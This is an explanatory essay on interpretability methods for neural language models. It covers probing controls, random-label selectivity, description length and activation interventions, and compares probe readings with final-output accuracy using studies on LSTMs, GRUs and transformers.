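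A model can also score well from the words alone on tests that look much harder. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* uses pairs like "The three children are not holding plants" and "The three children are not holding flowers", where the first sentence entails the second but not the reverse. One of the models adds up the word vectors in each sentence, ignoring word order. After training on some of these negated pairs, it correctly classified 95.5% of pairs with new nouns, compared with 90.0% for the transformer BERT and 50% for guessing.

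The word vectors came from earlier training on other text and apparently contained the relation between plants and flowers. ESIM, a model built from LSTMs, got 98.0% with such vectors and 35.5% without them. These models were trained to output entailment labels, so they aren't probes, but a probe could use the same shortcut.

### Random labels

A probe with many weights may memorise which words go with which labels. To measure how well a probe can do this, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict it, which they call a control task. The language model can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

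They tested this on ELMo, a language model whose LSTMs read each sentence in both directions, so its states also contain information about later words. The real task was to identify parts of speech, with 45 labels:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

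The large non-linear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on parts of speech, but it memorised far more. Reducing it to 10 hidden units made memorising harder and barely affected performance on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training and was the most popular way to limit it, didn't help.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which could explain its higher accuracy.

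A selectivity near zero would count against a claimed commitment, because the probe could have memorised its labels. But there are objections to the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb but has the same random label everywhere in the control task, so pure memorisation is the best way to solve that task but not the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its method reached 74.48% on random labels, although its other tests suggested that the method contributed little. It concludes that the control score doesn't measure the probe alone, since the representation may help too.

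Random labels for word-by-word probes should also account for position. In the language of dogs and foxes, commitments only appear after the third word, so a probe could get many "open" labels right just by recognising the first two positions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in transformers. One of its controls gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A probe that only recognises positions would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, but all 50 probes in the study's main comparison did better on the real ones.

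A probe on the word-counting network would look selective, although the network only counts words. There are 256 ways to sort the eight complete sentences into two groups, and a linear probe on the word counts can reproduce 104 of them. These include the correct grouping for each kind of commitment but exclude most random groupings. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore makes too strong a claim when it says that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property.

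### How many examples the probe needs

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needed far more examples than the other. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that accounts for this difference. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) explains the measure with a sender and a receiver. Both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels, which it transmits in blocks. If a probe gives the correct label $y_i$ the probability $p(y_i \mid h_i)$, transmitting that label takes $-\log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i)$ bits. After each block, both sides retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far and use it for the next block.

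Suppose there are 1,024 states, half of them labelled "entailed" and half "excluded". For simplicity, assume that the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability:

| Labels in block | Probability with network A | Probability with network B |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 128 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| **Total cost** | **98 bits** | **289 bits** |

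Both probes end up equally good, but the one on network A learns the pattern much sooner. Without a probe, encoding the labels would take 1,024 bits. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a second method, which adds a penalty for the probe's complexity to the number of bits needed to correct its remaining errors.

If encoding the labels takes as many bits with the trained network as with an untrained one or with the words alone, that counts against the claim that the commitment belongs to the model. A low number of bits isn't enough by itself to support the claim, because a probe can also learn a simple rule about words quickly.

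### The same words, different conclusions

The best protection against word matching is to test on sentences where it fails. "Some dog barked and no fox slept" entails that a dog barked, while "No dog barked and some fox slept" excludes it. Both contain the same seven words, so a probe on the word counts has to give them the same label and gets at most one right. If the probe on the hidden state does no better on many such pairs, the claim that the commitment belongs to the model fails.

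A word list that includes positions can still distinguish these sentences, because "some" comes first in one and "no" comes first in the other. The test should also include the four sentences about dogs that begin with "It is true that" or "It is false that", because no linear probe on separately stored words gets all four right.

Such tests can reveal very large errors. After ordinary entailment training, BERT got 94.4% of the pairs without negation right, but only 2.2% of those with "not". It apparently gave the same answers as it would have without the word. Researchers can also keep the text and change what it means, as Jin and Rinard did with a transformer trained on computer programs.

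### Changing the state

Even if the probe passes all these controls, the network might never use what the probe reads. To find out, researchers change the state and observe what the network does next. This is called an intervention. For a linear probe with the weights $w$, the simplest version is

$$h'_t = h_t + \alpha w$$

which raises the probe's score by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$. The network then continues from $h'_t$ as if it had computed this state itself.

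The bar in our example runs a tab for cola but sells water only for cash, so anyone who orders water pays. After "Mike ordered cola", we change the model's state until the probe indicates that he ordered water. The model should then continue "He drank his" with "water" more often and assign a higher probability to sentences in which he paid. The probability that he ordered nothing should stay low. Wang and Reid's edits to Mamba models often failed a similar test because the models output the new concept instead of what followed from it.

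The state could still store only the order, with the network inferring the payment when needed. To test this, we can start with "Mike ordered water" and change only the part of the state from which the probe reads payment. If sentences about paying become less likely while predictions about the drink stay the same, the network uses a stored conclusion about payment. If nothing changes, it may infer the payment from the order each time.

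A large enough change can disrupt any network, so the test should also show that random changes of the same size have no comparable effect. A failed intervention is hard to interpret too, because the network may store the same information elsewhere. In an LSTM, we would have to change both the memory cell and its gated output. But unlike a transformer, a recurrent network can't look back at earlier words to undo the change.

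Giulianelli and colleagues used their probes to change an LSTM language model's activations so as to preserve the subject's grammatical number. The model then predicted the correct verb form more often.

Probes can also find information in many more places than interventions can show it is used. In BERT, probes could read whether one noun was more general than the other at 34 of 36 locations. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* describes about 7 million swaps of activations between pairs of examples at the most promising location. If BERT used the relation there, swapping in the opposite relation should have reversed its answer. The swaps consistently had this effect within four groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, out of 2,678. Groups this large would be extremely unlikely by chance, but they cover only a small part of the data, and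 the search could have missed larger ones.

### Editing sentence structure before the next word

The closest precedent for a study of word-by-word commitments is *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (2022). Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues probed for grammatical structure rather than entailment, and they used GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL, which are transformers that predict the next word.

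In a sentence that begins "Even though the band left the party", "the party" may be the object of "left" or the subject of a new clause, as in "the party went on". Eisape and colleagues trained probes to predict the steps of a parser that builds the sentence's structure word by word. The parser keeps unfinished pieces in a stack. At each step, it either links the top two pieces, in one direction or the other, or moves on to the next word.

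Of the three probes compared, one used distances between activations, another passed the activations of the top two pieces on the stack through a small non-linear network, and the third used the whole prefix without a stack. The probe without a stack best predicted the parser's individual steps, but the non-linear probe with a stack built more accurate structures.

The probes also predicted the models' behaviour. In "Even though the band left the party went on", "the party" can at first be read as what the band left. Replacing "left" with "performed" rules out that reading, and both models then gave "went on" a higher probability. The probe's predicted structure changed in the same direction.

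For the intervention, Eisape and colleagues repeatedly changed the activations in small steps that made the probe more confident in one of the two structures. They did this before the model produced the next word, then measured the probabilities of continuations that fit each structure. With the non-linear stack probe, the probabilities changed as expected in several layers of both models. The largest effect was in layer 2 of the smaller model, where continuations like "went on" became about 8 times as likely. (Eisape and colleagues equate this with 3 nats, but a factor of 8 is 3 bits, and 3 nats would be a factor of about 20.)

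Changes based on the other two probes didn't have the expected effects, although one of these probes was the best at predicting the parser's steps. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it has found what the model uses. Even the successful changes didn't have the predicted effects on continuations that fit both structures or neither, so they may have altered more than the structure. Eisape and colleagues also describe the effects as small in absolute terms.

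Hanna and Mueller criticise the probe for assuming a parsing procedure that the model is unlikely to use. They searched the small transformer Pythia-70M for components of the activations that affected the next word, and found some that respond to subjects or objects. In sentences like the one about the band, they turned the subject components up and the object components down, and adjusted components that mark the ends of clauses. The model then preferred the reading in which the noun starts a new clause. Changing the same number of random components had no effect.

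### When the probe fails but the information is there

A failed probe doesn't show that a network lacks the information, as the sequence-repeating GRUs of Csordás and colleagues demonstrate. Csordás and colleagues trained them on a million sequences of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and tested how often different probes could recover the complete sequence from the state after the last symbol:

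| Hidden units | GRU repeats correctly | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Probe based on magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 1% | 2% | 92% |
| 64 | 97% | 1% | 4% | 97% |
| 128 | 100% | 31% | 55% | 100% |
| 256 | 100% | 89% | 98% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

With 64 units, someone who had tried only the first two probes might have concluded that the network had forgotten nearly everything.

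Csordás and colleagues first looked for a separate set of directions for each position, and then for each pair of neighbouring symbols. In the 64-unit network, interventions based on these ideas succeeded 0% and 1% of the time, respectively. They found a clue in the update gates. In the largest network, different gates closed abruptly at different positions, but in the 64-unit network they all closed gradually together, so each new symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the last.

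Suppose each symbol enters at 0.4 times the scale of the one before. The state after "cola, water, cola" is

$$1 \cdot \text{cola} + 0.4 \cdot \text{water} + 0.16 \cdot \text{cola} = 1.16 \cdot \text{cola} + 0.4 \cdot \text{water}$$

The largest part is cola, so the network outputs "cola" first and subtracts 1 · cola. Water is now the largest part, and once the network outputs and subtracts it, only the second cola is left. "Cola" has the same direction at every position, so no direction belongs to the third position alone. The successful probe also recovers and subtracts one symbol at a time. Interventions that replaced a symbol worked 87% of the time when Csordás and colleagues learned the scaling parameters, but only 21% when they fixed them.

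How a network produces its output affects how it stores information. GRUs with 64 units learned a different code when they no longer received their own previous outputs while repeating a sequence, and a linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences. Csordás and colleagues note that storage by magnitude works for recalling a list in order, but not for looking up arbitrary items. At any later word, a language model may need the fact that Mike ordered cola, so storage by magnitude seems less suitable for commitments.

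In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) followed up by probing simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs that copied or reversed six symbols. Linear probes did worse at some positions in the GRUs and LSTMs. They then approximated each state by multiplying a vector for each symbol with a vector for its position and adding the products. When the networks continued from these approximations instead of their own states, their output was correct 99.97% of the time on average.

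This is compatible with the failure of linear probes, which may be unable to separate the parts of a state even when the state is simply their sum. In Zhang and McCoy's scheme, a linear read-out is guaranteed to exist if the position vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Scales like 1, 0.4 and 0.16 don't meet this condition, because each is a multiple of the others.

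*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the GRU result alongside examples from transformers, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. It also describes a case in which linear probes did poorly because of their labels. Probes on a transformer trained on the board game Othello were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but 99% accurate when the labels were "mine" and "yours" from the current player's point of view. A probe for commitments might fail in the same way if the network stores whether a new statement agrees with an earlier one, but not whether either is true.

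Next-word probabilities can help distinguish a bad probe from information missing in the model's state. They can differ after "Mike ordered cola" and "Mike ordered water" only if the state distinguishes the drinks.

### Networks that output meanings

Comprehension networks don't need a separately trained probe, because they output a value for each situation. A fixed formula converts these values into the inference score, so the scoring step can't memorise labels or learn what words entail.

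However, the output layer is itself a trained read-out of the hidden state, and it was trained to produce the meanings. The score therefore measures how well the whole network has learned to produce them, not an independent inner belief. Frank and Haselager's networks show how much the read-out can contribute. Their recurrent connections were random, so training them amounted to training a probe on an untrained recurrent network.

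An Elman network passes only its hidden state from one word to the next, so changing the output vector for "Mike ordered cola" would not affect how it processes the rest of the text. To test whether a commitment influences later processing, we would have to change the hidden state instead.

### Which controls to run first

For a recurrent language model, it makes sense to start with the sentences and the words-only probe, because they show whether the test can succeed before anyone examines a network. If the words alone give a perfect score, the sentences need to change. If the probe on the hidden state fails at first, it is worth trying other kinds of probe and other labels before concluding that the information is missing. Interventions come last because they need a probe that has found something.

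| Control, in order | What we can claim if the result holds up |
|---|---|
| Sentences with the same words, and a probe on the words alone | The state contains more than separately stored words |
| An untrained network | Training made the commitment easier to read |
| Random labels, including labels shuffled within each position | The probe didn't just memorise words or positions |
| Description length | The probe can learn to read the commitment from few examples |
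| Changes to the state, compared with random changes | The network uses what the probe reads when it predicts later words |

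## Internal readings compared with final-output accuracy

Suppose a network reads sentences like "Mike ordered cola and Anna ordered water" and has to say, after the last word, what Mike ordered. It gets all 1,000 test items right. But the two people order different drinks in every item, so the network can ignore everything except the last word and answer with the other drink. Its hidden state then contains only the latest word:

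| Words so far | What Mike ordered | What the state contains |
|---|---|---|
| Mike ordered | open | "ordered" |
| … cola | cola | "cola" |
| … and | cola | "and" |
| … Anna ordered | cola | "ordered" |
| … water | cola | "water", which gives the answer "cola" |

The network's state after "Mike ordered cola and" is the same as after "Mike ordered water and", so no probe could find Mike's order in it. Word-by-word readings would expose the shortcut even though every answer is correct. A different test would also expose it, but only if someone thought to include items like "Mike ordered cola and Anna ordered cola", after which the network answers "water". If half the items were like this, its accuracy would drop to 50%.

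The example also shows when accuracy alone can be evidence about a network's state mid-sentence. If a recurrent network answers correctly after both "Mike ordered cola and Anna ordered cola" and "Mike ordered water and Anna ordered cola", its states after "and" must differ. The original test never combines the two beginnings with the same ending, so even a perfect score doesn't require different states.

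### Four combinations of answers and readings

| | Readings right at every word | Readings wrong at some word |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | The network probably works out the meaning as it reads | The network uses a shortcut or draws the conclusion later, or the probe misses the information |
| **Answer wrong** | The network has the information but doesn't use it, or the probe does the reasoning | The network probably hasn't learned this, and the first wrong reading shows where to look |

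A reading is right here if it matches what the prefix settles, whether or not it matches the network's answer.

We have the best evidence that the network has learned to interpret sentences word by word when its answers and readings are both right and the readings pass the controls for probes. Even then, readings can add detail about the last word. For example, the comprehension network of Venhuizen and colleagues averaged a cosine of 0.99 but an inference score of only 0.88.

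When the network's answers are right but the probe's readings are wrong, the likely explanation depends on where in the sentence the readings fail. The network computes its answer from the state after the last word, so if the answers are reliably right but a probe can't recover them from that state, the probe is at fault. A failure earlier in the sentence could mean that the network uses a shortcut, or that it draws the conclusion only when a question requires it. The probe might also be reading the wrong part of the network. When Wang and Reid tested Mamba-2 on correcting typing errors, their lens scored 0.706 on the state matrices but only 0.303 on the vector at the current word.

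Wrong answers with correct readings are harder to interpret in a language model, because its training rewards likely text rather than correct answers. The model might encode the right information but answer "yes" because "yes" is the more common reply. When the answer and the readings are both wrong, the readings can still help narrow down the problem. If Mike's order disappears from the state when the network reads "and", the problem is in the network's memory, and changing the question won't help.

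### Finding Donna's parent's friend

Paperno (2022), in *On Learning Interpreted Languages with Recurrent Models*, trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs to identify the person that a phrase such as "Donna's parent's friend" refers to. In a world of four people where Donna's parent is Garry and Garry's friend is Bill, the phrase refers to Bill. These are comprehension networks, which output what a phrase means and never predict a word.

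The languages had four names (Ann, Bill, Garry and Donna) and four relations (child, parent, friend and enemy). Relations followed the name in one language ("Ann's child's friend") and came before it in the other ("the friend of the child of Ann"). Paperno generated the relations between the people at random for each run, so a network couldn't exploit a general preference for one person.

Each training set contained all the shorter phrases and about 80% of the longest ones. The rest of the longest phrases served for validation and testing. With up to three names and relations per phrase, there were only 71 training phrases and 6 test phrases. With up to seven, there were 18,567 and 1,475. Under the curriculum, training started with the shortest phrases and added the next length after every ten passes through the data. These are the average accuracies for ten LSTMs and ten GRUs:

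| Names and relations in the test phrases | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ann's child's friend" | 94% | 92% | 88% | 92% | 92% |
| The same, without a curriculum | 34% | 25% | 29% | 30% | 28% |
| "the friend of the child of Ann" | 9% | 35% | 16% | 30% | 17% |

Guessing gives 25% accuracy. The gated networks learned the task only when they could combine the words from left to right and saw the short phrases first. The simple recurrent networks did worse, especially on longer phrases.

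Paperno attributes the difference to what a network has to remember. While reading "Donna's parent's friend", it needs to keep track of only one person at a time. "The friend of the parent of" doesn't yet identify anyone, so the network has to remember which person each possible next name would lead to. With four people, there are $4^4 = 256$ ways to assign a person to each name. The networks apparently didn't learn to keep track of this. They gave the same answer for "the enemy of Ann", "the friend of the enemy of Ann" and "the child of the enemy of Ann", ignoring everything before the last few words.

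This shortcut may also explain why the accuracies in the last row go up and down. If nobody is their own friend, enemy, parent or child, ignoring one relation always gives the wrong person. But a person's friend's friend is that same person, as is their enemy's enemy, their parent's child and their child's parent, so ignoring two relations gives the right person for at least 4 of the 16 possible pairs. The networks were right 9% of the time when they had one relation to ignore and 35% when they had two. Ignoring the extra words could produce the 35%, so it is not necessarily a first sign of learning.

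### What a reading after each word could add

Paperno suggests that the successful networks move from person to person as they read. Their state would represent Donna after "Donna", Garry after "Donna's parent", and Bill after "Donna's parent's friend". The accuracies support part of this, because a network that gets both "Donna's parent's friend" and "Donna's child's friend" right must have been in different states before it read "'s friend".

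But the accuracies don't show that the state after "Donna's parent" stands for Garry in the same way as the state after "Garry". The network might use separate codes for the two and learn separately how each continues. Paperno didn't probe the hidden states, so what they contain is an inference from the answers. To test it, we could train a probe on the states after single names and apply it to the states after longer phrases. If it found Garry after "Donna's parent", the network would be using a common code for people. (Garry would be an intermediate result and not a commitment, like the running total in arithmetic, because the phrase can continue.)

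There is some evidence that networks don't develop a common code by default. If the states after "Donna's parent" and "Garry" were the same, a network that knew Garry's friend would also know Donna's parent's friend, without any training on such phrases. Paperno tested this with LSTMs on phrases of one name and two relations, and varied the share of these phrases in the training data:

| Share of the longest phrases used in training | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
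|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the test phrases | 0% | 61% | 76% | 89% | 98% |

Once the networks had enough examples of this length, they could also interpret longer phrases. On phrases with four names and relations, the GRUs scored 96% and the LSTMs 99%. With seven, the GRUs still scored 96%, but the LSTMs fell to 77%. Readings after each relation could show whether the LSTMs' errors build up gradually or start at a particular word.

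### Recognising entailment between sentences

Mul and Zuidema (2019), in *Siamese recurrent networks learn first-order logic reasoning and exhibit zero-shot compositional generalization*, trained recurrent networks directly on entailment. Their sentences look like "all Germans love all Romans" or "some Europeans like some Italians", with "not" possible in four places. The same network reads two sentences separately. Further layers then compare the two final states and choose one of seven logical relations, such as entailment, contradiction or independence. An automatic theorem prover and a program that searches for counterexamples supplied the labels, so these networks, like comprehension networks, learned from information about meaning.

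The language allows about 40 million sentence pairs. The networks were trained on just under 30,000 of them and tested on about 5,000 others. The GRUs got 96.0% right, compared with 51.3% for a model that added up the word vectors and ignored their order. The GRUs even did slightly better than networks given the grammatical structure of each sentence, the best of which scored 94.1%.

Each "not" makes a sentence one word longer, so tests on new lengths are also tests on new numbers of negations. Mul (2018), in *Recognizing Logical Entailment*, an earlier thesis on the same networks, reports one such test that they failed and one that the gated networks passed:

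| Network | New pairs, familiar lengths | Trained on 5–7 words, tested on 8–9 | Trained on 5, 7 and 8 words, tested on 6 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 87.3% | 47.9% | 28.8% |
| GRU | 96.0% | 51.9% | 90.4% |
| LSTM | 94.6% | 54.5% | 88.8% |

Mul's explanation is that training on every length from 5 to 7 suggests that no others exist, while a gap at 6 suggests that there may be more. But the test on lengths 6 and 9 is also easier, because its sentences have at most one more negation than any training sentence, whereas those in the test on lengths 8 and 9 have up to two more. We can't tell from accuracy whether the networks fail on longer sentences because they misread the extra negations or because the comparison layers receive unfamiliar states.

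Mul and Zuidema also tested the best GRU on new words, using fixed word vectors learned from other text. Replacing "children" with "kids" lowered accuracy from 98.3% to 91.9%, but replacing "hate" with "detest" lowered it from 97.4% to 48.2%. When they replaced all five nouns with similar ones, such as "Parisians" for "Romans" and "French" for "Italians", the GRU got 86.7% right. When the new nouns were animals, religions or American places, it scored between 56% and 59%. The logical relations between the nouns were the same, so its logical ability depended partly on the topic.

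### What the GRU's states revealed

Mul trained linear probes on the best GRU's hidden states after each word. They recovered these properties:

| Property | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Type of word (noun, verb, quantifier or "not") | 99.9% |
| Whether "not" comes directly before the word | 99.5% |
| Depth of the word in the sentence's grammatical structure | 99.1% |
| Position of the word | 75.3% |
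| Whether a more general or a more specific word could replace it | 62.5% |

The high scores are less impressive than they look, because a network that retains only its last two words has enough information for the first two properties, and an untrained GRU might do well on them too. The last property is the most relevant to entailment. "All Italians love some Germans" entails "all Romans love some Germans", because Romans are a kind of Italian in this language, while "some Romans love some Germans" entails "some Italians love some Germans". The probe easily identified words to which the property doesn't apply, but for the others it predicted the right direction only slightly more often than the wrong one.

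Mul concludes that this property doesn't contribute to the GRU's success. I think that goes too far, because a linear probe may be unable to find it. After "all", the first noun can be replaced with a more specific one. Adding "not" before either "all" or the noun reverses the direction, so the replacement must be more general, and adding both restores it. A weighted sum of separately stored words can't follow this pattern, for the same reason it can't handle "It is false that no dog barked". The GRU could therefore store the quantifiers and negations separately and combine them later, and a linear probe would miss the direction. A non-linear probe might find the direction, but it might also compute the direction itself from the stored words.

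### Programs with unseen intermediate steps

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) compared internal readings with output accuracy throughout the training of a single model, a transformer with 350 million parameters. Unlike Paperno's and Mul's networks, it was trained only to predict the next token.

The texts were about a robot on an 8 by 8 grid. The robot could move forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Each text showed five grids before and after running a program, followed by the program, which had 6 to 10 commands. The model trained on 500,000 such programs. It never saw the grids partway through a program, so to find out where the robot was after the third command, it would have had to work out what the commands do.

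At test time, the model received five new pairs of starting and final grids and wrote a program. The program counted as correct only if it turned every starting grid into the right final grid. By the end of training, 92.4% of the model's programs were correct.

Jin and Rinard took the model's activations after each command it wrote and averaged them over the layers. They trained probes on these averages to predict which way the robot was facing, how far it had moved from its starting point, and whether there was an obstacle in front of it. At the end of training, the geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2% for a linear probe, 79.1% for a 1-layer neural network and 82.3% for a 2-layer network.

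The measurement was also repeated about every 5% of the way through training. In the second half, the probes' scores for reading the robot's situation from the model's activations rose together with the share of correct programs the model wrote. The $R^2$ was 0.904 for the linear probe, 0.886 for the 1-layer network and 0.821 for the 2-layer one.

The probe might succeed even if the model hasn't computed the robot's situation. The activations might store only the starting grids and the model's commands, and the probe might learn what the commands do. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands and calculated where the robot would then have ended up. They trained new probes to predict these alternative situations from the same activations. If the activations contained only a list of commands, the new probes should do about as well as the old ones.

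| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| 1-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| 2-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

All three probes did best with the real meanings, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the probe can't account for all of the original result. But the 2-layer probe lost only 1.7 points when they swapped the meanings of left and right, perhaps because a probe can derive the swapped path by reflecting the real one. The same probe still scored 76.1% when they changed the meaning of every command, so most of what a powerful probe finds here is not specific to the real meanings.

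The correlation of 0.904 comes from about ten points in the training of a single model, and many things improve together during training. But when the meanings of all the commands were changed, the linear probe's score was practically unrelated to the share of correct programs ($R^2$ = 0.004), so the probe didn't simply improve on any task as the model got better. The 2-layer network's $R^2$ was still 0.681 with the changed meanings, so its high correlation with the real meanings is weaker evidence.

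The experiment also shows that a reading can be right for a trivial reason. About a fifth of the way through training, the model responded to every test item with nine "pick up a marker" commands. The probes scored well at this stage because there were so few different situations to learn. They scored equally well with left and right swapped, so their accuracy did not reflect what the model had learned about turning.

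Jin and Rinard also looked for signs that the model plans ahead. The 2-layer probe predicted the situation two commands later with a score of 77.3%, slightly better than the 75.6% from knowing the current situation exactly and assuming it doesn't change. The two simpler probes didn't reach that level, and none of the three did for one command ahead.

### When task results vary but readings don't

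Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, report that language models contain information they fail to use. The researchers tested twelve transformers from four families on three tasks involving combinations of adjectives and nouns. In the first, a model had to identify that setting a new record entails setting a record, but that an alleged thief may not be a thief. In the second, it had to identify that a red car is a red vehicle, but that a small elephant isn't a small animal. The third tested whether models could distinguish a trenchcoat, which is a coat, from a turncoat, which isn't.

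The results varied widely within model families. On the first task, the base version of LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters had an $F_1$ score of 78.0, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 18.0. On the third, the accuracies of the twelve models ranged from 45% to 96%. Yet Dhar and colleagues found signs of the right distinctions inside all the models. Linear probes did better than chance on the first two tasks, as did a comparison of word representations on the third. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode how adjectives and nouns combine but often fail to use this information in their outputs.

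Some models may have earned their task scores by giving the same answer every time. On the second task, five models scored exactly 33.33, which is the score a constant answer would get if half of the items are entailments. On the first task, three models share the highest score, 78.49, which would fit a model that always chose an answer that is right for about 85% of the items. If they did this, the best result on that task didn't require any understanding of adjectives.

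The probes also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples of the task. A probe could learn that "alleged" usually goes with "not entailed", even if the model's internal states didn't encode what "alleged thief" means. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the internal information affects the answers.

### Answers that models settle on before writing them

An internal reading can also agree with the model's final answer when both are wrong. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the transformer Qwen3-4B simple arithmetic questions and had it write a few lines of working before answering. After each token, they compared the probabilities of continuations that answer "yes" and "no". This reading needs no probe because it uses the model's own output probabilities.

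Zhang and colleagues call the model committed from the point at which it prefers its eventual answer with a probability of at least 88% and never again favours the other answer. This differs from a semantic commitment, because it concerns what the model will write and not what the text entails. In one task, the model had to say whether the sum of two numbers was greater than the sum of two others:

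| Final answer | Committed before writing it | Not committed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 54 | 0 |
| Wrong | 8 | 2 |

Only 84.4% of the 64 answers were correct, but the reading matched the final answer in all 62 committed runs. That match is guaranteed, because a run counts as committed only if the preference agrees with the final answer. The more informative result is that the model settled on an answer in so many runs, and on average 31 tokens before writing it. In a repeat with stricter formats, the lead for the same kind of task was about 14 tokens, so its length depends on how the model has to present its work.

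In the eight cases the model got wrong, the internal reading predicted the model's answer but gave no sign that the model had encoded the correct one. If we had scored the readings only against the model's answers, all eight errors would have counted as successes, so we also have to compare the readings with the correct answers.

The study also shows that a strong preference at one point isn't enough to predict the final answer. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that stopped when the model had preferred the same answer over three tokens and the preference had passed the 88% threshold. In the three conditions that asked whether a sum was even, the rule predicted the final answer only 51–52% of the time, because the model often changed its preference later. In the comparison task, where the preference changed less often, the rule was right 95% of the time.

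### The case for accuracy

Final-output accuracy measures what the model does. A medical system that gives the wrong advice doesn't help the patient, even if a probe can find the right advice in its activations. To measure accuracy, researchers don't have to choose a layer, a type of probe or a label for every prefix, and two groups that use the same test and scoring rule should get the same result.

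Final-output accuracy depends on the choice of test items, just as an internal reading depends on the choice of probe. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training items and all 2,000 test items correctly, but it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign.

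They used the hidden states to find this error. Their method groups similar states and builds a simple machine from the groups to imitate the network. A learning algorithm builds a second machine from the network's outputs. When the two machines give different results for a string, the method runs it through the network to see which is right. The method found "25.net" in less than two seconds, while a search through random strings found no new errors in 400 seconds.

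Defenders of accuracy can reply that "25.net" is still a wrong answer, and that a better test would have included it. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes an older version of this argument by the philosopher Gareth Evans. In his example, a language has ten names and ten predicates, which can form 100 sentences. One speaker knows what each name and predicate means, and another has memorised the 100 sentences separately. Both understand the whole language equally well. Evans suggests that we could look for the difference in their internal states, or introduce a new name in one sentence and see who understands it in the others.

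### The case for internal readings

Evans's second suggestion requires us to know which difference to test for, which we can learn from internal readings. Li and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that track rearrangements of objects and found two methods of reaching the same answers. Some models first work out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even and then find the exact order, while others combine the rearrangements without this first step. Even the order of the training examples could determine which method a model learned.

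Both kinds of model were accurate on sequences of about the length they had trained on, but linear probes could read "odd or even" from the middle layers of only the first kind. The other kind, which skipped this step, generally remained accurate on longer sequences. A test on longer sequences would have shown which models did better, and the probes helped explain why.

Readings can also show where in a sentence an error occurs, which a wrong final answer can't. The usual objection is that the probe may have computed the result itself or detected information the network never uses. A reading can also predict correct answers without revealing how the model found them. In Kirin's study of the looped model Ouro, a classifier given only the words matched the probe at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question.

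Paperno's networks would allow a direct test of whether a reading has found a real error. Suppose a probe shows Garry after "Ann's child's friend", although the right person is Bill. If the network is really representing Garry at that point, it should answer "Ann's child's friend's enemy" with Garry's enemy and "Ann's child's friend's parent" with Garry's parent. Accuracy would only measure whether these answers are wrong, but the reading can be used to predict which of the three wrong people the network will output. A few dozen such phrases would be enough to check the probe.
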